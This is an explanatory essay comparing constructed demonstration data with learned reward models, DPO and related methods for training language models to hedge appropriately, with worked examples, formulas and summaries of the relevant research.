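# Learned reward models versus constructed data for training hard-to-specify behaviours in language models

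## Two ways to teach a language model a behaviour

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by sampling from them. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions, keep a certain tone, decline some requests and signal when an answer may be wrong. They have two broad methods for this later training. They can build examples of the wanted behaviour (constructed data) and train the model to imitate them, or they can train a second model (a learned reward model) to score any response, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Which method works better depends a good deal on the behaviour, and the choice is hardest for behaviours that people recognise easily but struggle to describe.

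Hedging, meaning wording that tells the reader an answer may be wrong, is one of these. Suppose a user asks in what year the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol opened. A hypothetical model answers the question a hundred times and gives 1864, which is correct, in about sixty of them. It could phrase a reply in any of these ways:

- A bluff: "It opened in 1864."
- A well-hedged reply: "I think it opened in 1864, but I'm not sure of the year, so check it before you print it."
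- An over-hedged reply: "Sources on historical structures can differ and I may make mistakes. It possibly opened at some point in the nineteenth century, but please consult a qualified historian."

The bluff reads exactly like a reply from a model that is right 99 times in 100, so the user has no reason to check it. The over-hedged reply is safe but nearly useless. Real training also produces this fault. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, lists "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the mistakes those models still made.

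In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer less bad, so whether a model should hedge depends on how likely its answer is to be right. The ranking does not quantify the differences between outcomes, so it does not determine how unsure a model should be before it hedges. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, so the stakes also matter.

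Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The usual measure of its absence is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and gets 60 right in each group, its ECE is ½ · 0.30 + ½ · 0 = 0.15. A low ECE does not guarantee useful hedging. A model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time overall has an ECE of zero, but its users can't tell which answers to check. For verbal hedges, somebody also has to decide what number "I think" stands for. OpenAI asks its models to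 use such phrases rather than percentages unless a user or developer requests figures.

### Behaviours that are hard to specify

A behaviour is hard to specify when competent judges recognise it more reliably than anyone can write rules or examples for it. To measure this, researchers can show judges a set of responses and count how often the judges agree on which ones show the behaviour. They can then have someone write rules or examples, produce responses from those, and count how often the same judges accept the new responses. The behaviour is harder to specify the further the acceptance rate falls below the agreement rate.

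Two examples from OpenAI show this difficulty for hedging. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a fixed procedure computes from any text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, and a model that has memorised it should state it without hedging; adding "if I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. The model has not memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it is not sure and recommend a proper tool. The two questions have the same form, but the right response depends on what the model has memorised, which a person writing examples cannot tell from the question.

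OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that not everything that matters about behaviour will reduce to explicit rules, and lists communicating uncertainty well as the first exception. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude, describes the trade-off between rules and judgement. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they fail in situations nobody foresaw. Judgement adapts to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. Both documents give developers' opinions about their own products and contain no measurements, though they agree with each other.

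A behaviour can be rare without being hard to specify. A model almost never writes in all lowercase unasked, so its default rate (how often it shows the behaviour before anyone trains it to) is near zero, yet one line of code can check for lowercase and a short script can produce ten thousand examples. A difficult task can also be easy to specify. A competition mathematics problem may be too hard for both the model and its trainers, but the specification is exact because a final answer either matches the correct one or does not. For some behaviours, competent judges disagree about what the model should do, such as whether an assistant should argue for one side on affirmative action. No training method will produce a common standard from people who do not share one, so somebody has to choose the standard.

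Hard-to-specify behaviours differ from disputed ones only in degree. People can recognise a good response more reliably than they can specify what makes it good, but their judgements are still noisy. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues had passed a screening test and worked from detailed written instructions, yet any two of them agreed on the better response only about 73% of the time.

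### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest way to use constructed data. The developer collects prompts and obtains for each one a response that shows the behaviour. A person may write it, a program may fill in a template, or another model may generate it. A prompt together with its response is a demonstration. Training then feeds the prompt to the model and reads off the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the demonstrated response. The loss on a response y to a prompt x is

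loss = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

where π, the policy, is the language model seen as a distribution over responses. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. An optimiser then changes the model's weights slightly so as to lower the total, and the process repeats over the whole set, often several times. The largest corrections fall on the words the model found least likely, which for a model that habitually bluffs will include the "I think" at the start of a hedge.

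*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the SFT loss as a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the training set. A model with enough capacity and data therefore ends up reproducing the frequencies in the demonstrations. If four in ten demonstrations hedge, and the model can find no relevant difference between the questions, it minimises this loss by hedging at random four times in ten. The data also has no labels marking responses as bad. The developer can convey what they know about the behaviour only through the choice of prompts and the wording of the responses.

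Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 passes over demonstrations from about 40 contractors, covering some 13,000 prompts. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but human ratings of the model's responses kept improving with further passes. So even in training on demonstrations, matching the demonstrated wording is not the same as producing responses that people rate highly.

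### Training a reward model

The second route starts from comparisons. The developer has someone mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, which makes a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is

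P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if four judges in five prefer the well-hedged reply about the bridge over the bluff, the fitted gap between them is log 4, or about 1.4.

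The reward model itself is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of token probabilities. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over the pairs. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher. Only differences within a prompt enter into it, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the consequence: adding any amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training aims for. A score of 3 on one question and 1 on another therefore says nothing about which answer is better.

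Reward models rest on the strong assumption that a single score can represent people's preferences. Lambert objects in *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback that preferences drift, depend on framing, have many dimensions and are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model can still predict people's choices about as well as the labels permit. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time, close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

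### The penalised objective and its optimum

The developer then uses the reward model to train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes similar responses more or less likely, depending on the score. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts.

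Maximising the score alone goes wrong. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy for that goal puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and that this would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice the collapse appears as repetitive, less fluent text. It also removes the spread of answers from which one can estimate a model's uncertainty, as with the hundred answers about the bridge. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the starting model π₀. For one prompt the objective is

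maximise Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, is short. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise Σ_y π(y) [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]

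Now define a new distribution q, with Z as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one:

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives log π₀(y) + r(y)/β = log q(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the minimisation leaves

minimise KL(π ‖ q) − log Z

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals q, so q is the optimum. To get q, we multiply each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to one. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to agents that act over many steps.

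Suppose the starting model answers the bridge question with a bluff 90% of the time, a well-hedged reply 5% of the time and an over-hedged reply 5% of the time. The reward is 0 for the bluff, 1 for the well-hedged reply and −1 for the over-hedged one. The optimum then depends on β as follows:

| β | Bluff | Well hedged | Over-hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 85.4% | 12.9% | 1.7% |
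| 0.5 | 70.5% | 28.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 24.8% | 75.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from its starting behaviour. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the hedged reply against the bluff by the odds that judges would give it, here 73 to 27, or a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.1, that factor is applied ten times, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. This turns a mild majority among the judges into a near-certainty in the model, and it would do the same to a mild bias. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Because the reward only multiplies the starting probability, a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

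Real training only approaches this optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a chosen distance; at that distance, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the quality the score stands for. The formula indicates the direction and relative size of the changes but predicts exact percentages poorly.

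### Direct preference optimisation and best-of-n

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same optimum to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on a difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the awkward constant Z cancels. Putting the policy in place of q leaves a loss that the developer can apply directly to preference pairs:

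loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and makes larger updates for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Standard DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, which saves compute but means that the policy learns only from responses already in the data.

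In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. If the well-hedged reply scores best and turns up in 5% of samples, it is chosen whenever it appears at least once. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 56% for n = 16 and 96% for n = 64. Every answer takes n times the computation. The developer can also do the extra sampling just once, by collecting the chosen responses and using them as demonstrations for SFT.

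### Three separate choices

That last recipe is an example of both methods. The contrast between constructed data and learned reward models combines three choices that a developer can make separately. The first is the training signal, which can be imitation of a response or comparison between two. The second is the source of the labels, which can be people or a program, including a trained model. The third is the source of the responses, which can be on-policy (sampled from the model in training) or outside (written by people or other models).

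| Recipe | Signal | Source of the label | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT in Ouyang and colleagues | Imitation | People, by writing the response | Outside |
| Reward model and PPO in Ouyang and colleagues | Comparison | People, by ranking | Mostly the SFT model, some from PPO models |
| Film-review experiment in Rafailov and colleagues | Comparison | A program (a sentiment classifier) | The SFT model |
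| SFT on best-of-n winners | Imitation | A learned reward model | On-policy |

In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues wanted continuations with positive sentiment. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with an existing classifier, which gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all, without any human labels. In the *Preference Data* chapter of his book, Lambert describes a more deliberate way to construct pairs. The developer prompts a model twice, once with an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g" and once without it. Both responses are then paired with the prompt that contains the instruction, and the response generated with the instruction is marked as preferred. Lambert reports that in narrow domains where code can check the result, such pairs can work better than pairs that judges have labelled for general quality.

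There is less evidence about where the responses should come from. Lambert holds that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write in different patterns, but he adds that this need is not well documented. He does not extend the claim to demonstrations, because SFT involves no contrast between responses.

The same construction works for hedging. A developer could put each question to the model fifty times, check the answers against a reference, and pair "It opened in 1864" with "I think it opened in 1864", marking the hedged version as better wherever the model is right less than, say, 80% of the time. The developer could then train a reward model on these preference pairs or run DPO on them. But the 80% threshold is a rule somebody wrote down, and it doesn't reflect the stakes or distinguish a graceful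 hedge from a clumsy one. When a program supplies the labels, comparison teaches the model only what the program's rule contains. For a behaviour that is hard to specify, comparison is useful because judges can see something in the responses that nobody has managed to write down. A developer can keep part of that gain while training by imitation, if people pick the best of several samples and the model imitates those.

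Experiments that compare the two methods usually change all three choices at once. In InstructGPT, training against a reward model beat SFT on responses written by contractors. The reward model was trained on human rankings of the model's own responses, so the advantage could have come from the comparisons, the human judgement in the labels or the use of the model's own text.

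## Why judging an answer can be easier than writing one

A common explanation for results like InstructGPT's is that judging a response is easier than producing one. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. Computer science has an exact version of it. For some problems, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known program can find one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The gap is less exact for tone or hedging, because no program can check those with certainty.

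As an argument for training a reward model, the gap has to support three claims:

- People judge the behaviour more reliably than they demonstrate it.
- A model needs fewer examples to learn to judge the behaviour than to learn the behaviour itself.
- Training the policy against the learned judge produces the behaviour that people had in mind.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

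### How far people's judgement reaches

People can only reward differences they notice. At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had contractors talk to two models at once and pick the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times. They turned these choices into Elo scores, which rate each model by its wins and losses against the others. Scores rose steadily as models grew from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues attributed the plateau to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two largest models were equally good.

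Judges can also contradict one another. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulated two coffee drinkers, one who likes it iced and one who likes it hot. For each pair of cups, the simulation picked a drinker at random and recorded the preference without the drinker's name. The model trained on the pooled preferences produced lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker likes. Similarly, when one simulated annotator preferred short sentences and another preferred long ones, the trained model wrote many sentences of medium length. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. Pooling annotators who dislike every caveat with annotators who want one everywhere could likewise teach a model to attach a mild hedge to everything.

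The two studies limit the claim that people judge answers better than they write them, but they don't test it directly, because neither compared people's judgements with what the same people would have written.

### Ranked and binary tasks

Askell and colleagues also provided early evidence on whether judging is easier to learn. They trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two ways on the same pairs of better and worse responses. One version of each model learned to imitate only the better response, while the other, a preference model (their term for a reward model), learned to give the better response a higher score. They then tested whether each version could pick the better response in new pairs, using the preference model's scores and the imitation model's average log-probability per token.

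The outcome depended on whether the responses lay on a scale of quality or simply passed or failed:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Preference model compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Choosing the better of two summaries; choosing the most sensible continuation of an event (HellaSwag); choosing the more pleasant of two scenarios (a utilitarian comparison) | Much more accurate, with a lead that often grew with model size |
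| Binary | Whether code passes its tests; the last word of a passage (Lambada); four sets of ethical judgements, on commonsense morality, justice, deontology and virtue | Little or no difference |

For the code task, researchers collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, deleted the code, and had models of several sizes write eight new attempts each. They ran the tests on these attempts and paired a passing attempt with a failing one to make each binary comparison for the preference model. To compare ranking by imitation with ranking by the preference model, they generated 100 new attempts per function and calculated how often the top-ranked of k attempts passed. The two methods did about equally well.

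Another possible explanation for the weak results on binary tasks is that imitation started from a strong position on them. The code models had already been trained on a lot of Python, and Lambada closely resembles the next-word prediction on which all language models train. Askell and colleagues point out that a similar experiment on mathematics problems, where answers are also either right or wrong, had a different result with thousands of times less data, and they suggest their strong imitation baseline as a reason. They also acknowledge that the line between ranked and binary tasks can be ambiguous, since code either passes its tests or fails, but its quality is more of a continuum. HellaSwag marks one ending per question as right, and they count it as ranked only because the other endings are less sensible, not false. Reclassifying one dataset would matter because there are only three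 ranked datasets.

### What a ranking adds

The result on ranked tasks arises because a developer imitating good responses must either keep only the best ones, which shrinks the dataset, or keep mediocre ones too and train the model to reproduce them. This dilemma mostly disappears on a binary task, such as writing a function that passes its tests, because all passing functions are equally good and the developer can keep them all.

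Imitating only the best response discards information that a full ranking would carry. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked up to nine responses at once. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking can carry up to 18.5 bits of information about a contractor's preferences, while naming only the best carries at most 3.2 bits. Noisy judges convey less in both cases.

Dumoulin and colleagues prove how much of this information a reward model can recover. Suppose an annotator's taste takes the form of a probability distribution p* over responses, and the annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with log p* as the score. The reward model that fits such comparisons best satisfies

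exp(r(y)) ∝ p*(y)

for every response y, provided that the pairs cover all the responses. So comparisons reveal how much the annotator likes every response relative to every other, including ones that would never come first. In a simulation with 32,768 pairs of numbers, a small network reconstructed a taste with two separate peaks from the comparisons alone.

A comparison also shows which parts of a response matter. The bluff about the Clifton Suspension Bridge and the well-hedged reply both contain the date 1864. If judges prefer the hedged reply, the date can't be the reason, and over many such pairs the reward model can learn to give hedging a higher score. Imitation raises the probability of every word in the hedged reply, including the date, and the loss doesn't mark the hedge as the part people wanted.

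The comparison measured only how well models ranked answers. Askell and colleagues did not train policies against their preference models here, though they expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to a preference model's accuracy. The imitation models had not been trained to rank, so we cannot infer from their weak scores how well they would have written. The code task came closest to testing generated behaviour, since it involved choosing among newly generated attempts. But for some models, the top-ranked attempt became less likely to pass when the preference model had more attempts to choose from.

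Their work offers a practical reason why a judge may need few examples of the target behaviour. Before training preference models on the target task, they trained them on large sets of public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. This earlier training markedly improved accuracy in models above about a billion parameters when only 500 pairs were available for the target task, even though the public data often had little in common with that task.

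### The objection from information

A reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from its training pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to make the most serious objection to the two-stage method. By the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Sampling new responses from the policy doesn't help either, because the reward model labels them, not a person. So training the policy directly on the pairs, as in DPO, skips a step that could only lose information.

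They turn this into a theorem. Any policy π defines a reward, namely the log-probability that it gives to a whole response, which is the sum over its tokens:

r_π(y) = log π(y)

Suppose that the reward models available to the developer are exactly the functions of this form. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs is then one and the same minimisation, whether we call the fitted object a reward model or a policy. The best reward model r̂ and the best policy π̂ therefore satisfy r̂(y) = log π̂(y). The reinforcement learning stage, in its simplest form with β = 1 and a bonus for varied output in place of the usual penalty, has the optimum

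π(y) = exp(r̂(y)) / Σ exp(r̂(y′)) = π̂(y) / Σ π̂(y′) = π̂(y)

where the sums run over all responses y′. The last step holds because the probabilities in π̂ already add up to one. Training a reward model and then a policy ends exactly where direct training ended.

For the bridge question, suppose direct training on the pairs gives a policy that bluffs 20% of the time, hedges well 70% and over-hedges 10%. The matching reward model has scores of log 0.2, log 0.7 and log 0.1, or about −1.6, −0.4 and −2.3. Reinforcement learning exponentiates these scores, which gives back the same 20%, 70% and 10%.

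The proof does not depend on the number of pairs or how well they cover the possible responses. The same equivalence holds between DPO and the reward-model route under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, as long as the network can represent the best possible policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result about demonstrations. A developer who has only demonstrations can make preference pairs by marking each demonstration as better than the model's own response to the same prompt. With a linear version of the loss, the model's own responses contribute zero to the update on average, again because probabilities add up to one. The average update is therefore identical to the update from plain SFT, so the pairs add no judgement that the demonstrations lacked.

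### A controlled test on summaries

In practice, training directly on preference pairs and training through a reward model produce different results. Swamy and colleagues compared the two on summaries of forum posts, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family and about 93,000 human preference pairs. For direct training, they ran ordinary DPO on those pairs. For the reward-model method, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries for each post.

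Both routes used DPO, which removed the usual difference between optimisers. The settings and number of training steps were also the same, so only the pairs differed. The reward-model route still won by about 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge. A further round with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

They consider five explanations for the difference and find all of them incomplete:

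- Samples from the current policy may be useful in themselves. But the reward model labels them, and it learned only from the original pairs. This reply is theoretical, and on its own it doesn't exclude a practical benefit.
- DPO on fixed pairs may fail to keep the policy near its starting point. Both routes used the same regulariser, and the gap remained.
- The extra samples may make the optimisation easier. Adding prompts from the SFT data nearly tripled the number of samples but hardly changed the win rate.
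- Reward models may make better use of varied data. When all the pairs came from one policy, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, the reward-model route only matched DPO if it started from the SFT model. Starting from the DPO policy, it still brought an improvement.
- Reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, despite having the same starting model and data. That difference itself needs an explanation.

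The remaining explanation is a more specific form of the generation-verification gap. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones. If the rule for judging summaries is simpler than the rule for writing them, a reward model will learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then limits the search to policies that are best according to some simple judge, while direct training has to search among all policies. In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes must learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than anything else, whereas a model that walks the maze must learn the right direction at every junction.

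This is compatible with the theorem because two collections can contain the same functions without the same ones being easy to learn. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, and in the optimal policy the probability of a token a after the text so far is

π(a | text so far) ∝ Σ exp(r(y))

where the sum runs over every complete response y that begins with that text and then a. Each choice has to take account of all the ways in which the response could continue. A reply that opens with "I think" has committed itself to a hedge before the date appears, whereas a reward model scores hedge and date together.

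### Shrinking the gap

If this explanation is right, small reward models should be good enough for summaries. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. The advantage of using a reward model should also disappear when writing is no harder than judging, and they tried two ways of creating that condition.

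One experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which cut the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Training with a reward model now improved on DPO by about one percentage point at most.

The other was to make judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. To judge by this standard, a reward model needs something like a table of all the reference summaries, and a policy with that table could copy them out. Training with a reward model brought no improvement over DPO. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

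Both results fit this explanation, but both experiments changed more than the gap in difficulty between judging and writing. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one method to beat another. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary for a new post, so the result may show only that an inaccurate reward model doesn't help.

Swamy and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With enough pairs, direct training should catch up, because the data would determine the right choice at every token. The gap stayed roughly constant at every size they tried. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small for direct training to catch up, which is plausible, but a constant gap would fit other explanations too. All these experiments concern summaries, and nobody has directly measured how complex the learned judges and policies are. Swamy and colleagues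 claim only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

They also compared two ways of learning from preference pairs, rather than comparing reward models with demonstrations. They expect the argument to extend to SFT and cite other work that suggests the same, but they did not test this in these experiments.

### Challenges from later work

Rafailov and colleagues' formula turns any policy into an implicit reward model that scores a response y as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Part of Swamy and colleagues' evidence is that these implicit reward models rank held-out responses less accurately than ordinary ones, which they attribute to the greater difficulty of learning to write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges this explanation by proving that a policy can learn to rank without learning to write. The policy can score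 every correct response above every wrong one by a margin δ while its probability of writing a correct one rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct response ends with a chance of at most about one in 45 million.

They confirmed this on the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward model could not produce a single valid route, but it identified the valid one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

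Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implicit reward models to their dependence on exact words. Raising a response's score in these models means raising the probability of its particular tokens, which can lower the probability of suitable synonyms. In a small experiment, they trained an ordinary reward model and an implicit one to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked these responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the ordinary model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time.

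Differences on real data were smaller. After training on general conversation, ordinary reward models judged 75% of new pairs correctly and implicit ones 65%. On mathematics and code, which neither had trained on, the implicit models did better, judging 72% correctly against 62% for the ordinary models.

These findings weaken the inference from ranking accuracy to the generation-verification gap. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may be one reason why policies trained with DPO write worse, but suggest that reliance on exact words may be another. The second possibility matters for hedging because "I think", "if I remember rightly" and "I'm not certain" all express uncertainty with different tokens. DPO on pairs that always use one of these phrases might teach the model that phrase rather than how to hedge in general.

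Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens when the networks are too limited to represent the right answer. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and obtain a different winner in different cases:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best behaviour | Both routes reach the best behaviour | DPO is at least as good |
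| Policy cannot | The reward-model route is at least as good | Neither wins in general; they tie if both networks can represent the same functions |

A constructed case with limited data supports the claim that judging takes fewer examples than writing. In this case, the true reward depends on only k of d possible features of a response. After training on n preference pairs, DPO has an error at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model that looks for a rule with few features can reduce the error to about k log(d)/n. For 10,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, the second figure is about 109 times smaller. The case proves that the advantage can exist, but it doesn't show how often real behaviours have such a convenient structure.

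### From a good judge to good behaviour

Training against the judge does not produce the intended behaviour if the judge is wrong in a way that more training can't fix. The right-hand column of Shi and colleagues' table covers this case, and real systems sometimes come close to it. InstructGPT, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Small judges were good enough for summaries, but they may not be for behaviours that require more knowledge to assess.

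Even a perfect judge can only choose among the responses that the policy produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, reaches this conclusion about online preference optimisation, in which the preference pairs come from the current policy or a recent version of it. Such training mostly reshapes what the model already does. This limit was not a problem in the summary experiments, because the fine-tuned models already wrote acceptable summaries and the reward model only had to find the better ones among 25.

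### Is hedging a ranked or a binary target?

Hedging combines a binary decision with a ranked one. The binary decision is whether a reply should hedge at all, given a threshold set by the developer, such as hedging whenever the model is right less than 80% of the time. The results on binary tasks give little reason to expect a learned judge to beat imitation on this decision, provided that the demonstrations match what the model itself knows. The decision also resembles the ROUGE-L experiment, because a reward model would need something like a table of the questions the policy gets right, and a policy with that table could already hedge in the right places.

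Some hedges are better than others, but no single wording is the correct one. "I think the bridge opened in 1864, but I'm not sure of the year" is better than "I may be wrong, but the bridge opened in 1864", because it tells the reader which part to check. Both are better than a paragraph of general caveats. People can rank these replies without knowing anything about bridges, and training a model to imitate one good example would discard most of what they know about which replies are better.

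OpenAI ranks five outcomes, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. Four of them come from combining two yes-or-no questions, whether the answer is right and whether the reply hedges, and the fifth is giving no answer. A judge who can't check whether an answer is right can't place the reply in that order. The case for a reward model trained on people's comparisons is therefore good for teaching a model how to hedge, but weak for teaching it when to hedge.

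## Why examples of hedging must match what the model knows

Suppose that two language models get the question about the Clifton Suspension Bridge. One gives 1864 in 99 samples out of 100, so it should state the year plainly. The other gives 1864 in 60 samples and scatters the rest over nearby years, so it should hedge. A contractor now writes a demonstration for this question. "It opened in 1864" suits the better-informed model but trains the other to bluff. "I think it opened in 1864, but I'm not sure" suits the worse-informed model but trains the other to hedge needlessly. No single reply is right for both, and the contractor sees only the question, not what each model knows. (A model "knows" an answer, in this sense, if it gives that answer reliably when sampled.)

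### Imitating someone who knows more or less

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, worked out what an imitating model ends up doing. Behaviour cloning is another name for training on demonstrations. Let h be a fact that the writer knows and the model does not. The best imitation averages over the values that h might have:

π(y | x) = Σ_h P(h | x) · P(y | x, h)

Here P(h | x) is the model's belief about the fact, and P(y | x, h) is the probability that a writer who knew h would write y. Sampling from this sum is the same as drawing a value of h from the model's beliefs and then writing as if the model had looked it up. If the writers always know the year and state it flatly, a model that is 60% sure of 1864 writes "It opened in 1864" six times in ten. The other four times, it states a wrong year just as flatly, because it learned from writers who never hedged.

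The reverse happens when the writers are unsure of facts that the model reliably gets right. If they hedge about the year, the model learns to hedge about a date it gives correctly 99 times in 100. Gao regards this as less dangerous than overconfidence, which gives the reader no sign that anything is missing.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, available as a podcast in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he illustrated it with questions about films. If a model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, a demonstration with that answer teaches it to answer from what it knows. If it has never seen the title of the Han Solo spin-off, a demonstration that gives the title teaches it to produce titles it does not know. Schulman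 added that demonstrations written by another model have the same problem, and predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would make things up more often.

Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Reinforcement learning can teach the timing only if the reward depends on whether the answer is right. This condition reconciles his proposal with the finding that people's comparisons teach the wording of a hedge better than its timing. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model, which was trained on rankings, did not measure how much better or more correct one answer was than another, and that labellers often lacked the information to check a claim.

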